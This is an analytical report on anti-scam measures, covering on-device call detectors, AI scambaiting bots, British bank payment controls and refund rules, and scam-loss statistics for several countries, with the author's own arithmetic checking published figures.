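The second page nevertheless credits synthetic-voice detection with preventing 290 billion won in losses. That is about 53 million won for each of the 5,500 calls, close to the average loss in a recorded case in 2025. LG Uplus therefore seems to have treated every flagged call as a scam that would have succeeded. If the 290 billion won refers to that first month, it is nearly three times the average monthly loss police recorded nationwide in 2025. The detector may well have helped some customers, but this estimate can't show how many.

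### Google's Scam Detection

Google's call detector, Scam Detection, also runs on the phone. It uses Gemini Nano, a small version of Google's Gemini model, on Pixel 9 and later phones, and smaller models on older phones. If a caller asks for gift cards to pay for a delivery, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a warning. The user can then end the call or mark the warning as a mistake.

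Google's *Use Scam Detection* lists 13 countries where the feature works: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Japan, India, Singapore and Australia. South Korea isn't on the list. The phone has to be in a listed country and have a SIM card from that country. In the United States, the feature works on the Pixel 6 and later. Elsewhere it works on the Pixel 9 and later, except the cheaper 9a and 10a. In 2026 Google announced that it was bringing the feature to Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones in the United States.

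Google's Scam Detection for calls is off until the user turns it on, while its scam detection for text messages is on by default. Google's explanation is that phones already store messages but normally don't store call audio. The call feature keeps no audio or transcript, and it never listens to calls with the user's contacts. It beeps at the start of a call and every few minutes after that so that everyone on the line knows it is on. A scammer who hears the beep might give up or make up an innocent explanation for it.

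Google has published no recall, precision or false positive rate for Scam Detection. Its help page warns that the feature is "not 100% accurate" and can't catch every scam. Google says Gemini Nano did better than other models in its tests. It also says, based on its research and a survey of early users, that warnings made people more careful. It gives no numbers for either claim. Google also cites a study it paid for, in which the security company Leviathan rated Android phones highest for protection against fraud. That study covered only features that are on by default, so it can't have tested Scam Detection for calls.

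Google describes an IT professional in California who got a call that seemed to come from his bank. The caller knew his name and address, and the number looked right. A scam warning made him hang up and check his account, where he found no fraudulent charge. His case shows that a warning can interrupt a convincing call, even for someone who knows how scams work, but not how many similar calls go undetected.

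### Why good detectors may still protect few people

A detector can help only if it is running, recognises the scam and persuades the user to stop. Let *a* be the share of potential victims whose phones are using the detector during the scam call, *r* the share of those scams that it recognises in time, and *h* the share of warned victims who refuse to pay because of the warning. The share of potential victims it saves is

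*a* × *r* × *h*.

Suppose 10% of potential victims have the detector on, it recognises 95% of scams in time, and half of the people it warns heed the warning. It would then save 4.75% of potential victims. Recognising every scam in time would raise that only to 5%, but doubling the number of users would raise it to 9.5%. A detector that recognises only 70% of scams would save 28% if 80% of potential victims had it on. On these assumptions, turning a detector on by default does far more good than improving one that few people use.

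The limited reach of KT's detector seems to be a serious weakness. By KT's own count, it analysed 46.8 million calls in a country of about 52 million people. That is less than one call per person per year, so most people's calls evidently never went through the detector. People who install two apps to protect themselves may also be more cautious than average, in which case the detector misses many of the people most likely to be deceived.

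Samsung avoids this problem on its newer phones by turning detection on for everyone. But it has to be especially careful about false alarms, because many people who get them won't have chosen the feature. The ministry's notice gives no error rate for Samsung's detector.

A false alarm on a billing call may lead someone to hang up on a genuine debt collector and miss a payment deadline. People who get several wrong warnings may also turn the feature off. KT planned to reduce such mistakes with a better model and a longer whitelist of trusted callers. But if the whitelist relies on the displayed number, a scammer who fakes a trusted number could avoid the warning.

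Limiting a detector to unknown callers reduces false alarms and protects privacy, but it creates another gap. Once a victim saves a romance scammer's number, Google's detector does not analyze that person's calls, even when the conversation turns to investments.

Privacy also limits how much companies can learn from their mistakes, because calls that stay on the phone can't help train a better detector. LG Uplus used to keep call recordings on the phone, but in 2026 it began asking users for permission to copy some of them to its servers in South Korea. Park (2026), in *LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집*, reports that the company will store these recordings for 18 months and use them for training. Users can refuse and still use the app. Deleting the app doesn't withdraw consent, so users who agree have to do that separately.

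LG Uplus normally needs permission from everyone on a call to collect the recording. If its detector flagged the call and the user reported it, one person's consent is enough, so the company doesn't have to ask the scammer. However, this exception doesn't appear to cover scams that the detector missed, which would be the most useful examples for teaching it to catch more of them. The company may therefore collect plenty of recordings that help it reduce false alarms, but few that help it detect new kinds of scam.

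Criminals can also take over the phone running the detector. Some persuade victims to install an app that intercepts calls, so that someone who dials the police reaches the scammer instead. LG Uplus looks for and blocks connections between its customers' phones and the servers that control these apps. It warns customers through the chat app KakaoTalk because the malicious app can delete text messages. GSMA reports that the company alerted about 3,000 customers in the first four weeks of this service in 2025. Because this defence detects connections to the scammer's servers, a more persuasive script or a better voice clone does not help the scammer evade it.

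KT has started to connect its call detector to banks. In April 2025 it began alerting K-Bank when the bank's customers received suspicious calls, and in May it agreed to work with the Korea Federation of Banks on similar links. A bank that gets an alert can watch the customer's account more closely or block withdrawals, which could protect someone who ignores the phone's warning. The bank also learns that its customer received a suspicious call, even if the recording never leaves the phone. If the call was legitimate, the customer may be unable to withdraw money until the bank accepts that the alert was wrong.

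## Bots that answer scammers

A scambaiting bot takes the victim's place and tries to keep the scammer talking, whereas a call detector tries to get the victim off the phone. Scambaiting means playing along with a scammer without intending to pay, and people were doing it long before language models existed. *Beyond the Prank* (2026), a study of human scambaiters, notes that some have helped police investigate scam operations, but that the overall effect of scambaiting is hard to measure.

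Early bots played recorded lines or sent fixed replies. A language model can follow the conversation and stay in character for days, and defenders can copy it as easily as scammers can copy a scam. The bots waste scammers' time and collect information such as scripts, phone numbers and bank accounts. The wasted time is easier to measure, but the information will probably stay useful for longer.

### How scammers end up talking to a bot

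TPG Telecom, whose brands include Vodafone in Australia, began sending some suspected scam calls to bots in April 2025. The bots come from Apate.ai, a company that grew out of Macquarie University. According to Niesche (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, TPG normally blocks scam calls before they reach customers. Diverting a call therefore protects the customer no better than blocking it, so any added benefit must come from what the bot does next.

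Diversion can also do more harm than blocking if the caller is honest. A clinic receptionist whose call is blocked can try another way to reach the patient, but one who is diverted may mistake the bot for the patient, confirm an appointment with it and reveal medical details. GSMA's *Apate.ai use case* (2025) reports that TPG restored wrongly diverted calls in under 20 seconds, but not how many there were or how the system recognised them. It also gives a "scam traffic detection accuracy" of 98%. If that means 98% of diverted calls were scams, about 5,600 of the first 280,000 came from honest callers.

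Decoy numbers avoid most of this problem. ACS's *Slang-speaking Aussie AI bots waste scammers' time* describes a network of phone numbers that Apate.ai runs only for scammers to find. No customer uses these numbers, so honest people have little reason to call them. If one call in ten to a decoy were a misdial, a bot that answered every call would be talking to a scammer 90% of the time, without any detector.

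Honest strangers can still contact a decoy by mistake or to be friendly. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for restricting its bots, which posed as ordinary social media users. The bots never started a conversation or revived one that the other person had dropped. A team member approved the first ten interactions with each contact and ended any conversation that didn't clearly look like a scam.

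Another approach is to let the intended victim decide. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Preserving Real-Time Scam Detection and Conversational Scambaiting*, combine a detector with a bot that can take over a live chat. The detector gives each incoming message a scam score from 0 to 1. One version keeps a running average that favours recent messages:

*e*(*t*) = φ × *s*(*t*) + (1 − φ) × *e*(*t* − 1).

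Here *s*(*t*) is the latest message's score, *e*(*t* − 1) is the previous average, and φ is 2 / (*T* + 1) for a conversation of *T* messages. If three messages score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, φ is 0.5 and the average moves from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.6. The system adds a score for the whole conversation to this average and alerts the user if the total passes a threshold. Another version adds up the message scores, which seems risky, because 40 harmless messages scoring 0.05 each would add up to 2.

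If the user agrees, the bot takes over. It drafts several replies, rejects any that could reveal personal details, and picks one that should keep the scammer talking. With stricter privacy filters, the bot leaked less but was also less engaging. The published scores rate the bot's replies, so they don't show how long real scammers would stay in the conversation.

Asking the user for consent prevents the bot from taking over an honest conversation against their wishes. But people who already trust the scammer will probably refuse, and those who accept could have stopped replying instead. The bot therefore mainly protects people other than the user.

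### What seven months of a scammer's time is worth

Niesche reports that by December 2025, TPG had diverted more than 435,000 calls and wasted the equivalent of seven months of scammers' time. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) also gives the seven-month figure. If this means seven months of continuous talking, the average call lasted about 42 seconds. The longest lasted 54 minutes, so many must have ended almost at once. Some may have come from automatic diallers and ended before a human scammer joined.

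In roughly eight months, the bots used up seven months of scammers' time, or about 5,100 hours. The 300-person division of one Myanmar compound described earlier would work nearly that much, 4,800 hours, in a single day if everyone did a 16-hour shift. At $6 an hour, 5,100 hours of labour would cost about $31,000. TPG also blocked 37 million scam calls outright that year, about 85 for every call it sent to a bot.

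GSMA credits the first 280,000 diverted calls with preventing more than $7.6 million in losses, an estimate based on the National Anti-Scam Centre's method. Those calls wasted a little over 100 days of scammers' time, which works out to roughly $3,000 in prevented losses per hour. If scammers made that much per hour, the Myanmar division would take in around $15 million a day. The estimate makes more sense as the value of keeping the calls away from customers, which blocking them would also have done.

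The British phone company O2 launched a bot called Daisy in November 2024. Daisy sounds like an elderly woman and talks about her cat and her recipe for lemon meringue pie. ISPreview's *O2 UK Reveals First Insights from AI Granny* (2025) reports that by late January the bot had spoken to more than 1,000 scam callers and wasted "hundreds of hours", with some calls lasting 40 minutes. Even 200 hours would mean about 12 minutes a call, far longer than in Australia. At $6 an hour, though, 200 hours is worth only $1,200. Daisy was also part of a public awareness campaign, and the publicity may have done more good than the wasted time.

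Scammers also began to recognise Daisy, apparently because colleagues in the same call centres were telling each other about their calls. Apate.ai gives its bots different ages, accents and temperaments, which should make them harder to identify.

The sums are small because there are few bots, but a decoy can cost a scammer a lot because it always replies. In the first section's example, each message cost 3 cents, one person in a thousand replied, and each victim paid $500. A conversation cost $20 with human labour and $1 with AI. Suppose 15% of the real people who reply end up paying.

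| | Human scammer | AI scammer |
|---|---|---|
| Average income from each real person who replies | $75 | $75 |
| Cost of finding that person and holding the conversation | $50 | $31 |
| Profit | $25 | $44 |
| Cost of messaging a decoy and talking to it | $20.03 | $1.03 |
| Decoys per thousand people needed to wipe out the profit | 1.2 | 43 |

A little over one decoy per thousand people would put the human scammer out of business, while the AI scammer could tolerate about 34 times as many. Decoys that waste time therefore work well against scammers who pay for labour, but much less well against those who automate it.

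Running costs support the same conclusion. The language models behind Spokoyny and colleagues' bots cost about $2 a day at their busiest, or at most about $100 over the seven-week trial. Scammers sent those bots about 21,000 messages. If each took 30 seconds to write, the scammers would have spent about 176 hours, worth roughly $1,050 at $6 an hour. On that estimate, the defenders wasted more than $10 of the scammers' labour for each dollar they spent on models, though this leaves out the cost of the defenders' phones and staff. A scammer using similar models would pay about as much per message as the defender.

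### Getting the account number

A scammer who wants a bank transfer has to give an account number. The account is often a mule account, which belongs to someone the scammers have recruited or tricked into passing on stolen money. The bank can freeze the account once it has the number, and a scammer can't hide the number from a bot without also hiding it from real victims.

*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) analysed five months of email conversations between scammers and bots based on ChatGPT. The bots wrote to 2,638 addresses that had already sent scam emails, which kept the risk of bothering honest people low. Scammers replied from 1,285 of these addresses, and about half of the rest no longer worked. The conversations averaged 13 messages over about ten days.

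The scammer disclosed a mule account in 466 conversations, or 18% of all attempts. The paper reports a 32% success rate among scammers who replied, but 466 out of 1,285 is 36%. The lower figure seems to come from a different count of replies, and the paper's totals vary elsewhere too, so the rate can only be given as about a third. Several scammers may also have named the same account.

The bots could probably have done most of this work alone, although a person checked every message before it went out. During one 34-day period, staff could also edit the bots' drafts, but they left 69% unchanged. Editing made little difference to the share of scammers who disclosed an account. Disclosures came sooner in that period, after 3.8 days on average instead of 8.9, but the shorter period also left less time for slow disclosures to appear.

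Getting payment details is harder when scammers build trust first. Spokoyny and colleagues talked to 568 such scammers on social media and WhatsApp. Excluding the shortest exchanges, conversations averaged 44 messages over eight days, and the longest had 487 messages over 46 days. Only 2.9% produced a cryptocurrency address and 3.7% an account name on the payment service Cash App, typically after 70 or more messages. A fifth of the scammers asked for a selfie, for which the team had prepared AI-generated photographs of people who don't exist.

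Commonwealth Bank in Australia runs a much larger operation. ReverseAU's *CBA AI Decoys Log 272,000 Conversations With Scammers* summarises a newspaper report from April 2026, when six employees were overseeing bots that held 2,249 conversations at once. In one, a scammer posing as Elon Musk offered to sell Tesla shares for bitcoin. After 258 messages in 48 hours, the bot persuaded the scammer to supply an Australian bank account instead. The bank account was more useful because a scammer can create a new cryptocurrency address for free but has to recruit someone or forge papers to get another bank account.

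By September the bots had held more than 350,000 conversations, according to Commonwealth Bank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* (2026). The bank uses the information to block further scams, but it doesn't report how many accounts this has helped to freeze or how much money it has saved.

The transcripts could also ease the shortage of real scam calls for training detectors, because a bot's conversation contains no real victim. TPG's fraud staff told Niesche that phone scam victims often remember only part of the call or feel too embarrassed to describe it. A bot can record the whole call, including a script that scammers started using that morning.

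### When both sides use bots

Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, simulated scammers who know that some of their targets are bots. The scammer starts with an estimate *p* that the other side is a real victim and revises it after each reply. If a real victim would give that kind of reply with probability *V*, and a bot would give it with probability *B*, the new estimate is

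(*p* × *V*) / (*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *B*).

If the scammer is 70% sure of having a real victim, then gets an odd reply that 20% of victims and 40% of bots would give, that confidence falls to 54%. The simulated scammer keeps going while the conversation seems worthwhile and reveals an account only near the end.

In the model, scamming became unprofitable when bots made up between 55% and 60% of the scammer's targets. The number of accounts scammers disclosed peaked at a lower share, about 45%, because scammers who expected more bots gave up sooner. A defender who wants to drive scammers away therefore needs more bots than one who wants to collect their account numbers. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the researchers fitted some of the model's values to the email trial and assumed the rest.

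The simulation also tested what happens when scammers automate. Each campaign started with 50 mule accounts and ended when bots had exposed all of them.

| Campaign | Bot conversations that exposed an account | Average profit per conversation | Conversations before the accounts ran out | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cost | 21.8% | 29.3 | 758 | 22,200 |
| Conversation eight times cheaper | 32.1% | 40.1 | 543 | 21,800 |
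| Normal number of contacts | 16.4% | 27.3 | 1,077 | 29,400 |
| Same bots spread over eight times as many contacts | 39.4% | 51.8 | 3,934 | 203,800 |

(Profits are in the model's own units. The last column multiplies the two before it.)

When conversation cost scammers less, each contact became more profitable, but they also stayed longer with bots and lost their accounts sooner, so total profit hardly changed. Collecting account numbers can therefore still work against scammers when wasting their time no longer hurts them. The two "normal" rows appear to use the same settings, so the difference between them gives an idea of how much results vary by chance.

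Reaching more people was far more valuable to the scammer. When the scammer had eight times as many contacts and the number of bots stayed the same, total profit rose about sevenfold. AI makes mass outreach cheap, so defenders would have to add bots as fast as scammers add targets. A phone company with plenty of spare numbers could perhaps do that, but Spokoyny and colleagues, who had to buy SIM cards, shared eight WhatsApp accounts among 37 invented people.

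Scammers will also get better at spotting bots. In the simulation, perfect detection cut the share of bot conversations that exposed an account from 22.9% to 2.4% when the bots didn't improve. Satyam and colleagues conclude that defenders gain if both sides improve at the same pace. However, the pairs of values they use to show this put the bots ahead at every step. One pair, for example, has 0.5 for the scammer's detection and 0.75 for the bot's imitation of a victim. There is also no reason to think that a step is equally hard on both scales.

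The real bots in the email trial reused phrases such as "let me know where to send the money" across many conversations, and a scammer's software could easily learn to look for them. Real scammers, unlike those in the model, can also replace lost accounts, so each disclosure raises their costs without necessarily ending the campaign. The increase depends on how much money passes through the account before the bank acts, and half of the disclosures in the email trial took more than three days to obtain.

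## Banks that stop suspicious payments

AI can rewrite a scammer's message in seconds or clone a voice, but it can't change banks' records. However convincing the scam is, the money has to go to an account, and the bank that runs it knows when the customer opened it, who has paid into it and how quickly the money left. The victim's bank knows how the victim usually spends.

The United Kingdom is a useful case because its banks publish detailed scam figures and, since October 2024, have had to refund most victims. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counts 248,070 cases of authorised payment scams in 2025. Victims lost £576.4 million, 19% more than in 2024, and got back £354.3 million (61%).

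### What a bank can see

Identity checks can't stop an authorised payment scam, because the real customer makes the payment. The bank has to judge whether the payment makes sense, using signals that legitimate payments also produce.

| Signal | Why it suggests a scam | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| New payee | Victims usually pay someone they have never paid before | So does anyone hiring a builder or renting a flat |
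| Unusual amount | A victim may empty a savings account | House deposits are unusual too, and scammers can ask for several small payments |
| Call in progress | The caller may be telling the customer what to do | People pay real bills over the phone, and many scams involve no call |
| Receiving account linked to earlier fraud | Scammers reuse accounts until a bank closes them | A new account has no record, and another bank may hold the evidence |
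| Odd behaviour in the banking app | A coached customer may hesitate or switch screens | A victim who believes the story may behave normally |

Banks combine many such signals. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for Britain's payments regulator, draws on data from banks and other payment firms and interviews with 11 of them. ("APP" stands for authorised push payment, the British term for a payment the customer makes.) One bank used 33 AI models to look for fraud, and its staff reviewed the payments the models flagged. Some firms used information from scambaiting to find mule accounts. UK Finance describes Scams Signal, a scheme in which mobile networks send banks real-time warning signs, much as KT alerts K-Bank in South Korea.

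The receiving account's history is most useful when banks share it, but firms told Frontier Economics that they still share little in real time. One small firm complained that the fraudsters it blocked opened accounts elsewhere.

Small, one-off payments are the hardest to catch. An £80 payment to a stranger for concert tickets looks like thousands of others, and one firm described prevention in such cases as "almost non-existent". Romance scams can also begin with payments too small to stand out. UK Finance found that victims of romance scams made 9.7 payments on average, so a bank gets several chances to notice the scam, but some of the money has usually gone by the time it does.

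### Interrupting a payment

A bank's mildest response to a suspicious payment is a warning on the screen. The bank can also ask what the payment is for, delay it, refuse it or telephone the customer. Since 30 October 2024, the law has let British banks hold an outgoing payment for longer when they suspect fraud. A delay gives staff time to investigate and customers time to think without the scammer on the line.

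Banks also use a service called Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. It covers about 99% of transfers over Faster Payments, the country's near-instant transfer system. If a scammer posing as a solicitor sends new bank details, the check may show that the account belongs to someone else. It is much less useful when the victim intends to pay the scammer. Someone who thinks a fake investment firm is genuine, for example, will expect to see that firm's name, or will accept the scammer's explanation for a different one.

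Talking to a customer can stop a scam payment when a warning has failed. Bank staff call this "breaking the spell", and it may take several calls, some lasting hours. Even then, some customers insist on paying. One large bank spent £3.6 million on more and better-qualified staff for this work, alongside better detection software. It reported detecting 53% of the value of attempted scam payments before they went through in 2025, up from about 37% in 2021.

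That 53% is a rare published estimate of recall in daily use. A bank can estimate recall better than a phone company can, because many victims of a missed scam ask for their money back. But in a survey the regulator commissioned, only 51% of victims had tried to get a refund. If all the scams this bank missed were worth twice as much in total as the missed scams it heard about, its recall would be 36%. People are probably more likely to report large losses, so the true figure may well be closer to 53%.

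Another firm reported that its weekly alerts rose by 207% and the value of the fraud it prevented rose by 193%, so the value prevented per alert fell by only about 5%. If the firm had already been catching most of the obvious scams, each extra alert should have prevented much less fraud than the earlier ones did. The firm could evidently stop more fraud, as long as it could pay people to check the alerts.

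A third bank added a notice to its app that tells customers whether the bank is really calling them, as the caller checks on Android phones do. The notice and new detection rules together reduced reports of scammers impersonating the bank by more than 70%.

Branch staff can also stop payments. Under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, they call the police when a customer seems to be the victim of a scam. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 came to their branch to pay another £15,000, while the roofers waited outside in a van. Police arrested both roofers. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million in losses in 2025, compared with £35.8 million that victims lost through branch payments, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of payment. But victims make only about 1% of scam payments through a branch, compared with 79% in a mobile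 app.

### Which scams are growing

| Type of scam | Cases in 2025 | Lost in 2020 | Lost in 2025 | Share of 2025 losses returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods that never arrive | 175,809 | £51.1m | £118.1m | 78% |
| Fake investments | 14,893 | £109.4m | £221.5m | 48% |
| Romance | 6,335 | £17.8m | £39.2m | 67% |
| Advance fees | 24,080 | £22.2m | £58.4m | 60% |
| Impersonating a bank or the police | 6,016 | £90.9m | £55.5m | 80% |
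| Impersonating another organisation | 18,435 | £55.8m | £36.9m | 80% |
| False invoices and changed bank details | 2,305 | £68.8m | £41.3m | 48% |
| Impersonating a company's chief executive | 197 | £4.8m | £5.6m | 20% |

In the first four types, victims pay the person they mean to pay, who turns out to be a criminal. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025. In the other four, victims think they are paying someone else, so a name check or a warning has a better chance of working. This second group accounted for more than half of all losses in 2020 but just under a quarter in 2025.

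Losses from scams that impersonate banks, police officers and other organisations fell by 37% between 2020 and 2025. Cloned voices and well-written messages, which should be especially useful for these scams, became cheap over the same period. UK Finance attributes part of the fall to publicity and to warnings during payment. Some scammers may also have moved to fake investments because those pay better.

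AI may have contributed more to the scams that grew. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports UK Finance's view that AI has made it easier to start running scams. But the loss figures don't record whether a scammer used AI, so they can't show whether this is right.

UK Finance also estimates where scams begin, using what victims tell their banks.

| Where the scam began | Share of cases in 2025 | Share of losses in 2025 |
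|---|---|---|
| Online | 66% | 32% |
| Calls and texts | 17% | 28% |
| Email | 1% | 7% |
| Elsewhere | 5% | 8% |
| Unknown | 11% | 24% |

Calls and texts accounted for 45% of losses in 2022, so their share has fallen a lot. Part of the fall may be due to record-keeping, because the share of losses with an unknown origin rose from 4% to 24%. But among losses with a known origin, the share from calls and texts still fell from about 47% to 37%.

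Banks say they prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, such as payments with stolen cards, in 2025. That was 70p of every pound that criminals tried to steal through fraud of this kind. UK Finance publishes no equivalent figure for authorised payment scams, so the 70p figure doesn't measure how often banks stop them.

### Making both banks pay

Before October 2024, refunds depended largely on which bank the victim used. Most large banks had signed a voluntary code, under which the sending bank refunded customers who had taken reasonable care. In 2023, banks that had signed the code refunded 68% of losses, while other banks refunded 17%. The bank that received the money generally paid nothing, so it had little financial reason to look for mule accounts.

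Since 7 October 2024, the sending and receiving banks have each had to pay half the refund. The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending bank can deduct up to £100. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning, but not if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made it harder to resist the scam. The rule doesn't cover international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers within one bank or ordinary disputes about poor goods.

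The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money they lost in scams the rule covered, between October 2024 and March 2026. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the victim had not taken enough care. The 88% is higher than UK Finance's 61% mainly because it excludes scams outside the rule. Frontier Economics, which used a broader count than the regulator's, found that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses.

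It is harder to tell whether the rule reduced scams. UK Finance reported that losses rose by 19% in 2025, but Frontier Economics found that the value of scams over Faster Payments was 21% lower in the year after the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Scam payments fell from 122 to 90 per million transfers. UK Finance dates a scam to when the bank closes the claim, which can be long after the payment, while Frontier Economics dates it to when the victim pays.

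To make the periods comparable, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months. UK Finance objected that this misses many romance and investment scams. The same cut-off applied before and after the rule, so reporting delays alone shouldn't have produced a fall. But if scammers moved towards frauds that take longer to discover, the measured losses would fall even if total losses stayed the same.

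The improvement may also be fading. Scam payments averaged 39,600 a month in 2023 and fell after the rule, but reached 44,600 in June 2025. Many were small, and some banks said scammers had begun asking for several small payments to avoid controls on large ones. Refunds under the rule reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest yet.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole fall to the rule. Frontier Economics is more cautious, because the rule applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. Its main evidence that the rule helped is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that ratio by 52% to 94%. Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, because firms with unusually bad figures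 in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next.

The interviews are more convincing. One firm outside the old code expected the rule to cost it £15 million to £20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review that introduced new detection models and a system for holding suspicious payments, and the firm said the expected cost was the main reason for the investment. Its actual losses were about half what it had forecast.

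Some scammers may have switched to payments the rule doesn't cover. Consumers' losses through international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the net fall would be £34 million instead of £73 million. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million, but most of that increase came before the rule took effect. The consumer group Which? has also pointed to a sharp rise in scam transfers within the same bank.

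### Honest payments that banks stop

Stronger controls also delay honest customers' payments, and nobody has published a good count of these delays. Firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures for false positives, held payments or delayed legitimate payments, so the number of legitimate payments that British banks stop for each scam they catch is unknown.

The limited evidence comes mostly from interviews. One firm said it had frozen more payments than ever, and another said it stopped fewer genuine payments as its system improved. Holding a business payment can leave staff without their wages. A consumer group described how an account freeze affected a woman who could barely leave home and relied on online banking. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles disputes between customers and banks, received relatively few complaints about delays, but many people probably put up with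 delays without formally complaining.

Checks meant to stop fraud can also prevent many honest payments. Open Banking lets customers pay a shop directly from their bank account. When one provider made customers use a card reader for their first payment to a shop, the share who completed their payments reportedly fell by about ten percentage points. Open Banking Limited puts fraud at about one in 6,000 Open Banking payments in 2025. At that rate, a check that stopped one payment in ten would prevent about 600 honest payments for every fraudulent one, even if it caught all the fraud. First payments to a shop are probably riskier than average, but even at ten times the usual fraud rate, the check would prevent about 60 honest payments for every fraudulent one.

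Counting the trouble caused to honest customers could change the verdict on the refund rule. Frontier Economics set the £73 million fall in scams against £44 million to £56 million a year in extra costs for banks, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. That sum doesn't include the time honest customers lost. If each false alarm caused a customer £5 worth of trouble, 3.4 million to 5.8 million extra false alarms a year would cancel the benefit. That is roughly one in every 800 to 1,400 Faster Payments transfers, based on the total of about 4.6 billion a year that Frontier's figures imply.

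### Where a bank should set its threshold

The earlier rule for blocking messages also works for payments, except that the bank loses only what it must refund. If *s* is the share of a payment *G* that the bank would have to refund, and *C* is what a false alarm costs it, stopping the payment saves the bank money, on average, when the probability *p* of a scam is high enough that

*p* > *C* / (*s* × *G* + *C*).

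Suppose a false alarm costs the bank £5 in staff time and lost goodwill. The average scam payment after the rule was £749. The table leaves out the £100 deduction and uses 2023 refund rates for the period before the rule.

| Bank | Share it refunds | Its loss from a missed scam | Probability above which it should stop the payment | Honest payments worth stopping to catch one more scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
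| Sending bank outside the old code | 17% | £127 | 3.8% | 25 |
| Sending bank in the old code | 68% | £509 | 1.0% | 102 |
| Receiving bank before the rule | 0% | £0 | Never | 0 |
| Either bank under the rule | 50% | £374.50 | 1.3% | 75 |
| One bank that pays everything | 100% | £749 | 0.7% | 150 |

The rule gave receiving banks and banks outside the code a reason to stop more payments. It slightly weakened the financial incentive for sending banks in the code, because they now split the cost of refunds with the receiving bank. Splitting the refund can still be worthwhile if it makes the receiving bank use what it knows about the account.

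Only about 0.009% of transfers are scams, so a bank needs strong evidence before the probability of a scam reaches a threshold of 1.3%. Suppose a new payee is 20 times as common in scam payments as in honest ones, and a call in progress is ten times as common. A new payee alone raises the probability to about 0.18%, and a call alone raises it to about 0.09%. If the two signals are independent, together they raise it to about 1.8%, and the bank should step in.

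The threshold also depends on the amount. For a £5,000 payment, the bank's half would be £2,500 and the threshold only 0.2%, so a new payee alone would almost be enough to justify stopping it. For a £50 payment, a bank that uses the full £100 deduction would owe nothing, so refunds alone would give it no reason to stop the payment, however suspicious. The same is true of most international transfers and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, although some banks restrict these anyway.

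This calculation also leaves out the trouble a false alarm causes the customer. If that trouble is valued at £5, the bank's 1.3% threshold for a £749 payment is also right for everyone involved, because the bank ignores half of the loss from a scam and half of the cost of a false alarm. If it is valued at £15, each false alarm costs £20 in total and the best threshold is 2.6%, so a bank that kept to 1.3% would stop too many honest payments.

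## Reported losses in South Korea, Singapore, Australia and the United States

The latest figures for South Korea, Singapore, Australia and the United States show large falls in losses in two of the countries and rises in the other two. Scammers who target these countries can use much the same language models and voice-cloning services, so those tools alone probably don't determine how much people lose.

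| Country | What the total covers | Period | Change in reported losses from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Voice phishing only | October 2025 to July 2026 | −43.2% |
| Singapore | All scams reported to the police | January to June 2026 | −17.9% |
| Australia | All scams reported to five organisations | 2025 | +7.8% |
| United States | All internet crime reported to the FBI | 2025 | +26% |

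These totals cover different sets of crimes. The Korean total in the first row leaves out romance scams, while the American total includes computer break-ins that involve no scam. The two falls are also more recent than the two rises, so timing could explain some of the contrast.

### South Korea's fall in voice phishing

South Korea's losses from voice phishing nearly doubled in the first half of 2025, and the government formed a task force that August. Cases kept rising through September and then dropped in October, according to The Korea Times' *Voice phishing crimes drop 40% thanks to tougher measures* (2026). Money Today's *Voice phishing incidents decline for 10th consecutive month…Losses down by 43%* gives the totals for the next ten months.

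| | October 2024 to July 2025 | October 2025 to July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20,900 | 12,554 | −39.9% |
| Losses | 1,113.7 billion won | 632.4 billion won (about $460 million) | −43.2% |
| Average loss per case | 53 million won | 50 million won | −5.5% |

Almost all of the improvement came from a drop in the number of cases. Scammers took nearly as much from each victim as before. This suggests that the measures mostly prevented or interrupted calls, and did less to limit how much a deceived person could send.

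The fall looks larger because the earlier period was unusually bad. Losses averaged about 111 billion won a month in that period and 63 billion a month over the ten months afterwards. If losses in early 2025 were near the earlier average, and had nearly doubled in a year, they were around 55 to 60 billion won a month in early 2024. The ten-month average is therefore roughly a return to the level before the surge. July 2026 was much better than that average, with 61.7% fewer cases and 74.9% lower losses than in July 2025, but it is only one month.

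The government introduced its main measures within about three months of each other.

| Measure | In use from | What it does | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sharing | October 2025 | Passes suspicious details between banks, phone companies and the police | 463,000 items shared; 66.4 billion won in transfers stopped |
| Emergency blocking | November 2025 | Suspends a scammer's phone number within 10 minutes, for seven days | 115,088 numbers blocked |
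| Call detectors as a standard feature | December 2025 | Warns people during suspicious calls | None |

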